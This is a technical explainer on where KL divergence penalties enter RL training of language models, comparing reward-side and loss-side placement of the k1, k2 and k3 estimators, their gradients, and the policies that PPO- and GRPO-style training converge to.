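# Divergence penalties in policy optimization: in the reward or in the loss

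## What is a divergence penalty, and where can it enter training?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring rule gives each action a number, called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the system's parameters to make high-scoring actions more likely. This can move the system's behaviour far from where it started, and developers often want to limit that movement. For example, a language model that has already learned fluent English should stay fluent while it learns to score well. The usual tool for this is a divergence penalty, a term that grows as the system's behaviour moves away from some chosen behaviour. Training trades this penalty off against the reward.

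A developer can put the divergence penalty in the reward or in the loss, which is the quantity that the optimizer minimizes. To put it in the reward, the developer subtracts the penalty from the score and then trains as usual. To put it in the loss, the developer leaves the score alone and adds the penalty as a separate term. Both methods are in common use. They are different computations, although they look interchangeable on paper because both weigh the same divergence against the same reward.

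### Policies, rewards and policy gradients

A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Some methods treat the whole response as a single action. The reward r is a number that scores the outcome. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from a second model trained on people's choices between responses. For mathematics or code, it often comes from a program that checks the answer.

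The aim is to raise the expected reward E[r], averaged over the policy's own samples. The difficulty is that an optimizer works by differentiation, and it cannot differentiate through a random draw. Policy gradient methods get round this with an identity from calculus, ∇π = π·∇log π. With the average written as a sum over actions, the gradient becomes

```
∇E[r] = Σ r·∇π = Σ π·r·∇log π = E[r·∇log π]
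```

The last expression is again an average over samples, so we can estimate it by sampling. The vector ∇log π for the sampled action is called the score function. It points in the direction that makes that action more likely, and the reward only scales it.

Because probabilities sum to one, the score function averages to zero over the policy's own samples. Subtracting a constant, called the baseline, from every reward therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A well-chosen baseline also makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, which replaces the raw reward as the weight on each sample's score function.

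Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A with reward 1 and B with reward 0, and the policy picks each half the time. If a single parameter θ sets the probability of A through the logistic function, the score function is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Without a baseline, a sample of A gives a gradient of 0.5 and a sample of B gives 0, for an average of 0.25. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from the reward makes the gradient 0.25 for both samples (0.5 × 0.5 for A and −0.5 × −0.5 for B), which removes the noise without changing the average.

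### KL divergence and entropy

To penalize movement, a developer needs a measure of how far apart two policies are. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy π and a reference policy π_ref, which is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The measure has two directions:

```
reverse KL:  KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π·log(π/π_ref)        averaged over samples from π
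forward KL:  KL(π_ref‖π) = Σ π_ref·log(π_ref/π)    averaged over samples from π_ref
```

Some papers swap the two names. Both quantities are zero when the policies agree and positive otherwise, but they are sensitive to different kinds of disagreement. In the earlier two-answer example, suppose the reference splits evenly between A and B. If training moves the policy to 80% A and 20% B, the two are close, with a reverse KL of 0.193 and a forward KL of 0.223 (using natural logarithms). If training moves it to 99% A, the reverse KL is 0.637 and the forward KL is 1.614. As B's probability shrinks towards zero, the reverse KL levels off at log 2, about 0.693, while the forward KL grows without limit. A forward penalty is therefore large when the policy stops doing something the reference would do, whereas a reverse penalty is large when the policy does things the reference almost never does.

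An entropy bonus is also a reverse KL penalty towards the uniform policy, up to a constant that doesn't affect training. The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −Σ π·log π, measures how random the policy is. With n actions, KL(π‖uniform) = log n − H(π), so increasing the entropy reduces the divergence by the same amount.

### The regularized objective and its optimum

Most of the methods in this field start from one objective:

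```
maximize  E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)
```

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. When the reward comes from a learned model, the main reason for the penalty is that the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives this reason and two others. The penalty acts as an entropy bonus, and in the paper's writing tasks it was part of the task definition, because human labelers judged style while the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

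The objective has an exact solution. Define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r/β) and dividing by whatever number Z makes the results sum to one:

```
π⋆ = π_ref·exp(r/β) / Z
```

Taking logarithms gives r/β = log π⋆ − log π_ref + log Z. Substituting this into the objective makes the reference policy cancel:

```
E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) = β·E[r/β − log π + log π_ref]
                     = β·E[log π⋆ − log π + log Z]
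                     = −β·KL(π‖π⋆) + β·log Z
```

The last term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when KL(π‖π⋆) is zero. This happens only when π equals π⋆. In the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert calls π⋆ the "reward-tilted reference". It never produces a response that has zero probability under the reference, and it shifts probability among the other responses towards those with high reward.

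In the two-answer example, the optimal policy chooses A 73% of the time when β = 1, 88% when β = 0.5, and 99.995% when β = 0.1. It stays somewhat random for any β above zero, whereas a policy that maximized reward alone would choose A every time.

The log-ratio log(π/π_ref) for a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so a penalty on the whole response can also be split into one penalty per token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for RLHF, in which the reward model's score is given at the end of the response and the KL penalty is spread over the tokens.

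### Estimating the divergence from samples

No program can sum over every possible response, so training code estimates the reverse KL from the responses that the policy happened to produce. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, set out three formulas that each need only the probabilities of the sampled action. They are known as k1, k2 and k3:

```
k1 = log(π/π_ref)
k2 = ½·(log(π/π_ref))²
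k3 = π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref)
```

The first estimator, k1, is the quantity that reverse KL averages. Its average is therefore correct, but it is noisy, and single values are often negative even though the divergence never is. The second is never negative and varies much less, but it is somewhat biased. Schulman built the third by adding π_ref/π − 1 to k1. This term averages to zero over samples from π, so the average stays correct, and it tends to be high when k1 is low, so the noise partly cancels. The result is also never negative.

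The table applies the formulas to the policy that answers A 80% of the time, with the even-split reference.

| Formula | Value if the sample is A | Value if the sample is B | Average over samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of bell curves. When the curves nearly coincided (a true KL of 0.005), the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2%. When the curves were further apart (a true KL of 0.5), the standard deviation of k1 was only slightly larger than that of the others, at 2 times the true value compared with about 1.7, and the bias of k2 rose to 25%. Schulman judged k3 the better estimator on these figures. But they describe the value of the estimate, and a loss term acts through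 its gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that differentiating k3 in the loss does not give the gradient of the reverse KL.

### The two placements

In the code below, `logp` and `logp_ref` are the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens under the trained policy and the reference policy. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a computed quantity as a constant when differentiating.

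```
# Reward-side penalty
log_ratio = logp - logp_ref
shaped    = reward - beta * stop_gradient(log_ratio)
adv       = stop_gradient(advantage(shaped))
loss      = -mean(adv * logp)

# Loss-side penalty
adv       = stop_gradient(advantage(reward))
penalty   = kl_estimate(logp, logp_ref)      # k1, k2 or k3, differentiated
loss      = -mean(adv * logp) + beta * mean(penalty)
```

A reward-side penalty is a fixed number by the time the optimizer runs. It can change the parameters only by changing the weight on the score function, as a lower score from the reward model would. Any processing applied to rewards, including the baseline and any rescaling, also applies to the penalty. If the method credits each token with the rewards that come after it, the token's weight also includes the penalties on later tokens.

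When the penalty is in the loss, the advantage contains only the task reward, and the optimizer differentiates the penalty formula directly at each token. The penalty therefore affects the update through its derivative with respect to the token's probability, and its value is useful only for monitoring.

### Two anchors that are easy to confuse

A typical training program uses two earlier versions of the model, the reference policy and the old policy, π_old. The old policy is the recent snapshot that generated the current batch of samples. Generating text takes a lot of compute, so programs often take several gradient steps on each batch, and after the first step the samples no longer come from the policy being updated. The ratio π/π_old corrects for the difference. It also measures how far the policy has moved within the batch, and many methods keep it close to one. The region in which they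 allow full-sized steps is called a trust region.

Anchoring to the old policy limits the size of each update, but the old policy moves along with training, so small updates can still add up to a large drift. Anchoring to the reference policy limits the total distance. Lambert describes the combination as double regularization and notes that language-model training often takes only one gradient step per batch. The ratio to the old policy is then exactly one, so the trust region never constrains the update, and of the two restraints only the penalty towards the reference has any effect.

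The terminology is confusing because programmers sometimes call π_old the reference, and the 2017 paper that introduced PPO also described a variant with a KL penalty towards the *old* policy, which has little to do with the PPO penalty in RLHF. The reference also isn't always fixed for a whole run. In the iterative procedure of *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a mathematical language model, the old policy is replaced at every step and the reference at the start of each longer round. Resetting the reference lets the policy move further from where it started. If every round reached its optimum under the same reward, k rounds would end at the same policy as a single round with β/k, according to a derivation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

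### Where the main methods put the penalty

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes several small steps per batch and uses clipping to remove the incentive to push π/π_old outside a narrow band. It estimates advantages using a value function, a second network that predicts future reward. In RLHF, PPO normally subtracts the divergence penalty from the reward at each token, so the value function learns to predict future reward minus the penalties.

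Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the clipping and drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is called group normalization. Standard GRPO puts the penalty in the loss and uses k3 to estimate the divergence.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other, without sampling during training or using a separate reward model. It rearranges the closed-form optimum above so that β·log(π/π_ref) replaces the reward. The reference policy therefore appears in the loss itself, and there is no separate penalty to add to either the reward or the loss.

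Maximum-entropy methods, common in robotics and simulated control, add a multiple of the policy's entropy to the reward at each step. The best-known, soft actor-critic, uses the entropy term both in the targets that train its critic (the value network) and in the loss that trains its actor (the policy). Other actor-critic methods add an entropy bonus only to the actor's loss.

### How the penalty moved from the reward to the loss

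Divergence penalties predate language models. They come from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes reward while staying close to a prior policy. Shah and colleagues note that the penalty in KL control is typically part of the reward. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied KL control to sequence models. They used a network trained to imitate data as the prior policy, then trained a new network to earn rewards based on music theory while staying close to that prior. In 2019, Jaques and another group of colleagues applied the same methods to dialogue, with rewards inferred from how people responded.

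Ziegler and colleagues cited both papers when they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on human preferences later in 2019. They trained with PPO on the modified reward r − β·log(π/π_ref), a reward-side penalty with k1. Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore varied β, raising it when the measured KL was above a target and lowering it when below. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe shaped later RLHF, kept the penalty in the reward, and in 2024 *DeepSeekMath* described a per-token penalty in the reward as the standard approach.

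*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO and moved the penalty to the loss to avoid complicating the calculation of the advantage. In GRPO's simplest form, every token of a response shares one advantage, which depends only on how the response's reward compares with the other rewards in its group. With a penalty in the reward, that comparison would also have depended on each response's divergence, and a separate penalty for each token would have required a separate advantage for each token. The paper also replaced k1 with k3 on the grounds that k3 is unbiased and always positive, which are both properties of the estimate's value.

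GRPO adds the penalty to the loss for convenience, and many later algorithms adopted this as their default. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made GRPO widely known in 2025, also added the penalty to the loss. Many other projects that train on checkable answers have since dropped the reference penalty. Lambert finds that where the penalty is still used, GRPO code usually adds it to the loss and PPO code usually subtracts it from the reward.

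## Do the two placements give the same gradient?

The two placements give the same gradient if each uses the right formula. Using k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss gives the exact gradient of the reverse KL. Moving the same formula from one placement to the other changes the gradient. Moving k1 from the reward to the loss removes its effect, and moving k3 from the loss to the reward can push the policy away from the reference policy instead of towards it.

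The derivations below treat a whole response as a single action and assume on-policy samples, meaning the policy being updated generated them. Language-model training often departs from both assumptions, and later sections cover the effects.

### The two parts of the gradient

Let k stand for any of the three formulas. Its average over the policy's samples is E[k] = Σ π·k, with the sum running over all possible responses. The policy's parameters enter this sum twice. They affect k, because every formula contains π, and they affect the weight π, because the policy determines how often each response turns up. The product rule therefore gives two terms:

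```
∇E[k] = Σ π·∇k   +  Σ k·∇π
      = E[∇k]    +  E[k·∇log π]
        estimate    sampling
        part        part
```

The estimate part, often called the path-wise derivative, measures how the formula's value changes on a fixed set of responses. The sampling part, often called the score-function derivative, measures how the mix of responses changes. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) state the result for any function of the sample and call it the generalized policy gradient theorem.

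An ordinary reward, such as the score a checking program gives to a mathematical answer, does not depend on the policy's parameters, so its estimate part is zero and only the sampling part matters. A divergence estimate does depend on those parameters, so in general both parts matter.

Each placement computes one part of the gradient and drops the other. Loss-side code passes the sampled responses to automatic differentiation as fixed data. The software differentiates the formula at those responses but ignores how the policy affects which responses are drawn, so it returns only the estimate part. In reward-side code, the stop-gradient sets ∇k to zero, and the policy gradient then multiplies the value of k by the score function, which gives only the sampling part. Whether a placement gives the right gradient depends on what the missing part would have contributed.

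### k1 works only in the reward

The average of k1 is exactly the reverse KL, so the two parts of its gradient must add up to the reverse-KL gradient. The reference policy is fixed, so differentiating log(π/π_ref) gives ∇log π, the score function, which averages to zero. The estimate part therefore vanishes and the sampling part is the whole gradient:

```
∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[log(π/π_ref)·∇log π]
```

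Reward-side code with k1 computes exactly this expression, so it is correct even though it drops the estimate part. Loss-side code with k1 keeps only the estimate part, which averages to zero and does not depend on the reference policy π_ref.

The loss-side term pushes down the probability of every sampled response with the same weight β, as if β were subtracted from every advantage. These pushes cancel on average but not within any one batch, so the term adds only noise to the gradient. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the inverse of using a baseline, because the constant adds noise instead of removing it.

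The earlier two-answer example shows the difference. The policy chooses A 80% of the time, and the reference is evenly split. The score function for the single parameter θ is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B, and the log-ratios are 0.470 for A and −0.916 for B.

```
k1 in the reward:  0.8·(0.470)(0.2) + 0.2·(−0.916)(−0.8) = 0.222
k1 in the loss:    0.8·(0.2)        + 0.2·(−0.8)         = 0
```

Training minimizes the penalty, so the positive gradient of 0.222 lowers θ and moves the probability of A back towards 50%. The zero gradient leaves the policy unchanged.

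### k2 gives the exact gradient in the loss

By the chain rule, differentiating half the squared log-ratio gives the log-ratio times the score function:

```
∇k2 = log(π/π_ref)·∇log π
```

This is the expression that k1 produces in the reward. The two agree for every sampled response, provided that nothing else, such as a baseline, has altered the reward-side penalty. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected gradients are equal, assuming that the samples are on-policy, that the reference policy does not depend on the parameters, and that it gives some probability to every response the policy can produce.

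They present the equivalence as a new finding, but Tang and Munos (2025) had already made the same calculation in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. Tang and Munos also noted that multiplying the log-ratio, with its gradient stopped, by log π gives the same gradient. This product is the reward-side form.

k2 succeeds here even though it is the only one of the three formulas whose average is not the reverse KL. Its full gradient is not the reverse-KL gradient either, but loss-side code drops the sampling part of the gradient, and for k2 the remaining part is the reverse-KL gradient. A formula's accuracy as an estimate therefore doesn't determine its accuracy as a loss. k1, for example, is an unbiased estimate but useless as a loss.

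### k3 in the loss gives the forward-KL gradient

Differentiating k3 gives a different weight on the score function:

```
∇k3 = (1 − π_ref/π)·∇log π
```

The constant 1 averages to zero, as it did for k1. In the remaining term, averaging over the policy's samples multiplies by π, which cancels the π in the denominator:

```
E[∇k3] = −Σ π·(π_ref/π)·∇log π
       = −Σ π_ref·∇log π
       = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)
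```

The last step follows because the forward KL is Σ π_ref·log π_ref − Σ π_ref·log π, and only the second sum depends on the parameters. The penalty in standard GRPO therefore has the gradient of a forward KL, even though the logged value estimates the reverse KL. Lowering the forward KL raises the average log-probability of responses drawn from the reference, which has the same effect in expectation as ordinary imitation training on text that the reference model wrote. In the two-answer example, the gradient is 0.300 instead of 0.222, so it has the same direction and is somewhat larger.

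Tang and Munos, like some others, swap the names of the two directions. They call KL(π_ref‖π) the *reverse* KL, so their finding that k3 in the loss "incidentally minimizes reverse-KL divergence" is the same result. Shah and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues use the names as they appear here. The safest way to tell which direction a paper means is to check which policy supplies the samples in its definition. Tang and Munos also call k1, k2 and k3 "vanilla", "squared" and "variance reduced".

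### k3 in the reward can push the policy away from the reference

Reward-side code multiplies the value of k3 by the score function. Since k3 is k1 plus π_ref/π − 1, the result splits in two. The k1 term contributes the reverse-KL gradient, as before. The added term contributes E[(π_ref/π)·∇log π], which is the forward-KL gradient with its sign reversed. Together they give

```
E[k3·∇log π] = ∇[KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π)]
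```

Shah and colleagues derive this split, including a version for sequences of tokens, and treat the forward-KL term as a bias. The next step goes beyond their paper and is a new derivation, not a published result. Write π = π_ref·(1 + ε), where ε is the relative change in a response's probability, and expand both divergences in powers of ε. The first-order terms sum to zero because both policies' probabilities sum to one, which leaves

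```
KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref·(ε²/2 − ε³/6 + …)
KL(π_ref‖π) = Σ π_ref·(ε²/2 − ε³/3 + …)
difference  = Σ π_ref·(ε³/6 + …)
```

Near the reference, each divergence works as a penalty because its squared terms grow whichever way the policy moves. Subtracting one divergence from the other cancels these terms exactly and leaves a cubic term that can be positive or negative. Close to the reference, the difference therefore barely pulls the policy back, and in some directions it weakly pushes the policy away.

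The push can become strong further from the reference. In the two-answer example, the reverse KL minus the forward KL is −0.030 when the policy chooses A 80% of the time and −0.977 when it chooses A 99% of the time. Training minimizes this quantity, so the penalty pushes the policy even further from the reference. Its gradient at 80% is −0.078, compared with +0.222 for k1 in the reward. With two answers and an evenly split reference, the gradient has the wrong sign everywhere except at the reference.

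This happens because k3 is never negative. Answer B has become rarer than it was under the reference, so the penalty should make it more likely again. With k1 in the reward, B's penalty is −0.916β, which acts as a bonus. With k3, B loses 0.584β of its reward and A loses only 0.095β, so B becomes rarer still. A penalty in the reward must be able to go negative, because its sign distinguishes responses that have become too rare from those that have become too common, even though a negative value looks like a defect in an estimate of a divergence. k2 is never negative either, so it has the same fault when used in the reward.

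This may help explain why language models collapsed in training when Shah and colleagues put k3 in the reward, but the link is a conjecture. They suggest high bias and high variance as the cause, and their runs involved a task reward and long responses, which the two-answer example leaves out.

### All six cases

The table lists each formula in each placement, with the coefficient that multiplies the score function. The last column gives the expected gradient in the two-answer example. A positive gradient moves the policy back towards the reference.

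| Formula and placement | Coefficient on ∇log π | Expected gradient | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | log(π/π_ref) | Reverse KL, exactly | 0.222 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | Zero | 0 |
| k2 in the reward | ½·(log(π/π_ref))² | Gradient of E[k2] minus reverse-KL gradient | −0.049 |
| k2 in the loss | log(π/π_ref) | Reverse KL, exactly | 0.222 |
| k3 in the reward | π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref) | Reverse-KL gradient minus forward-KL gradient | −0.078 |
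| k3 in the loss | 1 − π_ref/π | Forward KL, exactly | 0.300 |

The two k3 rows add up to 0.222, the reverse-KL gradient, because together they contain both parts of the product rule. Shah and colleagues point out that adding a penalty to both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient in on-policy training. This works for k1 and k3 because their averages equal the reverse KL, but not for k2, whose rows add up to the gradient of E[k2], a different quantity.

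Every row is a coefficient multiplied by the score function, and Liu and colleagues use this to translate between the placements. They find the reward-side equivalent of a loss-side formula by differentiating it with respect to log π and treating the result as a fixed penalty. This turns k2 into k1 and k3 into 1 − π_ref/π. In this simple setting, any loss-side penalty of this kind therefore has a reward-side equivalent with the same gradient, and PPO's usual penalty and GRPO's differ only in their coefficients.

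### How strongly each penalty pulls

The penalty effectively subtracts β times the coefficient from a response's reward. A positive coefficient makes the response less likely, and a negative one makes it more likely. The next table compares the exact reverse-KL coefficient with the one k3 produces in the loss.

| π/π_ref | k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 6.91 | 0.999 |
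| 10 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −0.111 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −99 |

When the policy is close to the reference, the choice of placement hardly matters. Liu and colleagues describe the k3 coefficient as a first-order approximation to the log-ratio, with an error of roughly ½·(π_ref/π − 1)². This agrees with the forward-KL result, since forward and reverse KL match to second order near the reference and their gradients match to first order.

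The two coefficients differ widely when a response becomes much more common than it was under the reference. The log-ratio keeps growing, but the k3 coefficient never reaches 1. If a response has an advantage greater than β, a k3 loss therefore cannot stop the policy from making it more likely, however far the policy has moved. Liu and colleagues expect this to happen often late in RLHF training, when the policy has concentrated on responses that score well.

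The ratio for a whole response can easily become large. A response of 500 tokens has a ratio of 1,000 if each token is, on average, 1.4% more likely than under the reference. Standard GRPO code applies k3 to each token separately. The ratio for a single token is usually much closer to one, so the approximation is better, although some tokens can still have extreme ratios.

For responses that have become rare, the k3 coefficient is far larger in magnitude than the log-ratio. The −99 in the table matters less than its size suggests, because the policy produces such a response only a hundredth as often as the reference would. Weighted by its probability, each response contributes its score function times π − π_ref, which is never large. The problem is that most batches contain none of these responses, so the pull comes in rare bursts, when one appears with an enormous weight.

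Liu and colleagues show that the variance of the k3 coefficient equals the chi-squared divergence, E[(π_ref/π − 1)²], which can grow without limit. In the two-answer example, this variance rises from 0.56 to 24.3 as the probability of A goes from 80% to 99%, while the variance of the log-ratio falls from 0.31 to 0.21. The low noise that Schulman measured for the value of k3 therefore doesn't carry over to the gradient when the policy has drifted far from the reference.

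For developers who want a bounded coefficient, Liu and colleagues discuss a penalty from MiniMax-01, a 2025 language model. The penalty comes from the squared difference between the two policies' probabilities instead of a KL divergence, and its coefficient, π − π_ref, always lies between −1 and 1.

### Measurements on small problems

The algebra can be checked on problems small enough to calculate the true gradient. Tang and Munos used a bandit problem, a single choice from a fixed set of 100 options ("arms"). They gave the reference policy random preferences among the arms, added a second set of random numbers to those preferences to create the trained policy, and repeated each experiment 100 times.

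As the number of samples per gradient estimate increased, the error of the correct estimate (k1 in the reward or, equivalently, k2 in the loss) kept falling. The errors of k1 and k3 in the loss levelled off at a higher value, which shows that their remaining error was bias, not noise. Subtracting a baseline made the correct estimate only slightly less noisy.

They then removed the reward and tried to bring the policy back to the reference, using four samples per step. The correct gradient reduced the reverse KL, as expected. With k3 in the loss, the divergence also fell, but more slowly. It makes sense that it fell, because the forward and reverse KL both reach their minimum when the policies match. With k1 in the loss, the divergence rose, probably because zero-mean noise made the parameters drift randomly. Once a reward is present, the two KL penalties no longer lead to the same policy,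 as the next section explains.

Shah and colleagues ran a similar check on sequences. Their model generated strings of zeros and ones, and two parameters controlled how the probability that the next digit was a one depended on the number of ones before it. The researchers tested k1 and k3 in both placements, comparing each gradient with the exact one over 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each.

Only k1 in the reward had low bias. The k3 estimator had high bias and high variance in both placements, and its bias in the reward was the largest of all, which fits the derivation above. The gradient of k1 in the loss had relatively low variance, but its average is zero whatever the true gradient is. Shah and colleagues measured k3 in the loss against the reverse KL of the whole sequence, so its error comes partly from the change from reverse to forward KL and partly from applying the loss digit by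 digit, which ignores each digit's effect on later ones.

Both experiments use the reverse-KL gradient as the standard of correctness. They confirm that k3 in the loss gives a different gradient, but they can't establish whether using it is a mistake.

### Is k3 in the loss a bug?

Tang and Munos call it "a *bug* rather than a design". Their best argument concerns where the regularization comes from. The zero-average term that Schulman added to k1 can be multiplied by any number λ:

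```
k_λ = log(π/π_ref) + λ·(π_ref/π − 1)
```

The average of k_λ is the reverse KL for every λ, but putting k_λ in the loss gives an expected gradient of λ times the forward-KL gradient. Setting λ to 2 instead of 1 therefore doubles the strength of the penalty, and setting it to 0 removes the penalty. All of the regularization comes from an optional correction for noise, so it seems unlikely that anyone designed it that way.

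Zhang and colleagues treat the direction of the KL as the designer's choice and derive separate losses for forward and reverse KL. They also interpret k3 as an "unnormalized" KL, which adds a correction for distributions whose probabilities do not sum to one. The correction is zero for ordinary policies, but it gives k3 a purpose beyond reducing noise.

Their forward-KL loss even has the same form as k3. It penalizes w − 1 − log w, where w is π/π_old, and takes its samples from π_old, the policy the penalty pulls π towards. Those samples do not depend on the parameters being trained, so the gradient has no term from the sampling distribution, and differentiating the loss gives the correct forward-KL gradient.

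This does not amount to a defence of GRPO's code. Zhang and colleagues read GRPO's penalty as an attempt at the reverse direction and fault it for leaving out the ratio π/π_old, which should multiply k3 when the samples come from an older policy. The omission matters even when the samples are fresh. The ratio then equals one, but its derivative is the score function, so including it restores the missing sampling part:

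```
w = π / stop_gradient(π)                          # equals 1
∇(w·k3) = (k3 + 1 − π_ref/π)·∇log π
        = log(π/π_ref)·∇log π
```

With this one extra factor, k3 in the loss gives the exact reverse-KL gradient.

The two papers therefore agree about most of the mathematics and disagree mainly about intent, where the evidence favours Tang and Munos. *DeepSeekMath* justified k3 as an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL, but the gradient of k3 is not an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL's gradient. A developer who wants a forward-KL penalty can still deliberately use k3 in the loss, since for a single action it gives the exact gradient of a true divergence. No similar argument supports k1 in the loss, which has no regularizing effect, or k3 in the reward, which minimizes a difference that can fall below zero.

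For language models, k3 is harder to justify as a deliberate choice. When code applies k3 token by token, the earlier tokens in each response are sampled from the trained policy, whereas a forward KL over whole responses would sample them from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the result is not the gradient of any existing divergence between whole responses.

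## Does the placement change the policy that training converges to?

In a one-step problem, where a whole response counts as a single action, placement alone does not change the optimum. A penalty in the reward and a penalty in the loss lead to the same policy if they have the same expected gradient. For example, subtracting k1 from the reward and adding k2 to the loss both lead to the reward-tilted reference, π_ref·exp(r/β)/Z. Adding k3 to the loss, as standard GRPO does, gives the gradient of the forward KL, so training converges to a different policy.

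This comparison assumes exact gradients, enough training to reach the optimum, and a policy flexible enough to give each response any probability. With k1 in the loss, the penalty adds nothing to the expected gradient, so training converges to the policy that maximizes reward alone. With k3 in the reward, training maximizes E[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π_ref‖π). This objective has no maximum because the forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), grows without limit as the probability of any response under π approaches zero.

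The reward-tilted reference depends on the reward and β only through the ratio r/β, so scaling up the reward has the same effect as scaling down the penalty. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) use this to train for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, this objective has the same optimum as the ordinary one with β divided by k·(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the optimal policy's success rate on the prompt. A developer can either divide β by this factor or multiply the reward by it. With graded rewards, the factor varies between responses to the same prompt, and only changing the reward still gives the exact optimum.

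### The optimum with k3 in the loss

A k3 loss effectively subtracts β·(1 − π_ref/π) from each response's reward, so the expected update is

```
E[(r − β + β·π_ref/π)·∇log π]
```

If the bracket were larger for one response than for another, the update would shift probability towards the first. The update is therefore zero only when the bracket has the same value for every response. Writing that value as λ − β gives

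```
r + β·π_ref/π = λ
π = β·π_ref / (λ − r)
```

The constant λ must be larger than the highest reward, or some probabilities would be negative. As λ rises from that point, the sum of the probabilities falls steadily from infinity to zero, so exactly one λ makes them sum to one. Multiplying the first equation by π and summing over all responses gives λ = E[r] + β, where the average is over the new policy. Since λ is larger than the highest reward, the average reward at this optimum is always within β of the highest reward.

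Tang and Munos give the same formula. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derive it from the forward-KL objective with a Lagrange multiplier. They show that a forward-KL penalty with reward r has the same optimum as a reverse-KL penalty with reward −β·log(λ − r), plus a constant. This second reward keeps the responses in the same order but stretches the differences between high rewards relative to those between low rewards.

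### A worked example

Suppose the reference policy gives a common answer 90% of the time and a rare answer 10% of the time. The common answer earns a reward of 0 and the rare one a reward of 1.

With β = 0.5, the reverse-KL optimum multiplies the rare answer's weight by exp(2), or 7.39. This raises its weight to 0.739, against 0.9 for the other answer, so the rare answer gets 45% of the probability. For the forward KL, λ must satisfy 0.45/λ + 0.05/(λ − 1) = 1, which gives λ = 1.0854, so the rare answer gets 0.05/0.0854, or 59%.

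The table shows the rare answer's probability at the optimum for other values of β.

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 17% |
| 1 | 23% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 86% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 91% |

When the penalty is strong, the two optima are close, and the forward KL lets the policy move slightly more. The order reverses at a β of about 0.31, where both optima give the rare answer a probability of 73%.

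The flip comes from how each penalty changes with probability. At an optimum, the penalty must cancel the difference in reward, so the two answers' penalty coefficients must differ by 1/β. The coefficient is log(π/π_ref) for the reverse KL and 1 − π_ref/π for the forward KL.

At β = 0.5, the required difference is only 2. The forward-KL coefficient of the rare answer can never exceed 1, so the penalty does little to limit that answer's growth, and its probability ends up higher than under the reverse KL. At β = 0.1, the required difference is 10, and most of it has to come from the common answer. Under the forward KL, the common answer's probability stops falling at a tenth of its reference value, where its coefficient is about −9. The reverse-KL coefficient depends on a logarithm, which changes much more slowly, so the common answer's probability falls to about 1/2,200 of its reference value.

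In general, reverse KL makes probability depend exponentially on reward, while forward KL makes it depend on the reciprocal of λ − r. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) uses the reciprocal form to show that the total probability of all options except the best is at most β times their reference probability, divided by the gap between the best and second-best rewards. In the example with β = 0.1, this bound is 9% and the actual probability is 8.9%. Halving β to 0.05 roughly halves the actual probability, whereas under reverse KL it divides the common answer's probability by about 22,000.

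The flip also appears in Zhang and Ba's altered reward. When the true reward gap is 1, the forward-KL optimum matches the reverse-KL optimum for a gap of 1.27 at β = 0.5 and 0.45 at β = 0.1.

Tang and Munos tested whether training reaches the predicted policy. In their bandit problem with 100 arms, they gave each arm a random reward, started the policy at the reference and followed estimated gradients of the combined reward and penalty. With the correct reverse-KL gradient, the policy moved towards the reward-tilted reference and ended closer to it when each step used more samples. With k3 in the loss, larger samples brought the policy steadily closer to β·π_ref/(λ − r), but its distance from the reward-tilted reference levelled off. The policy had a separate parameter for each arm, so the experiment supports the formula under conditions close to its assumptions.

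### Rare responses and diversity

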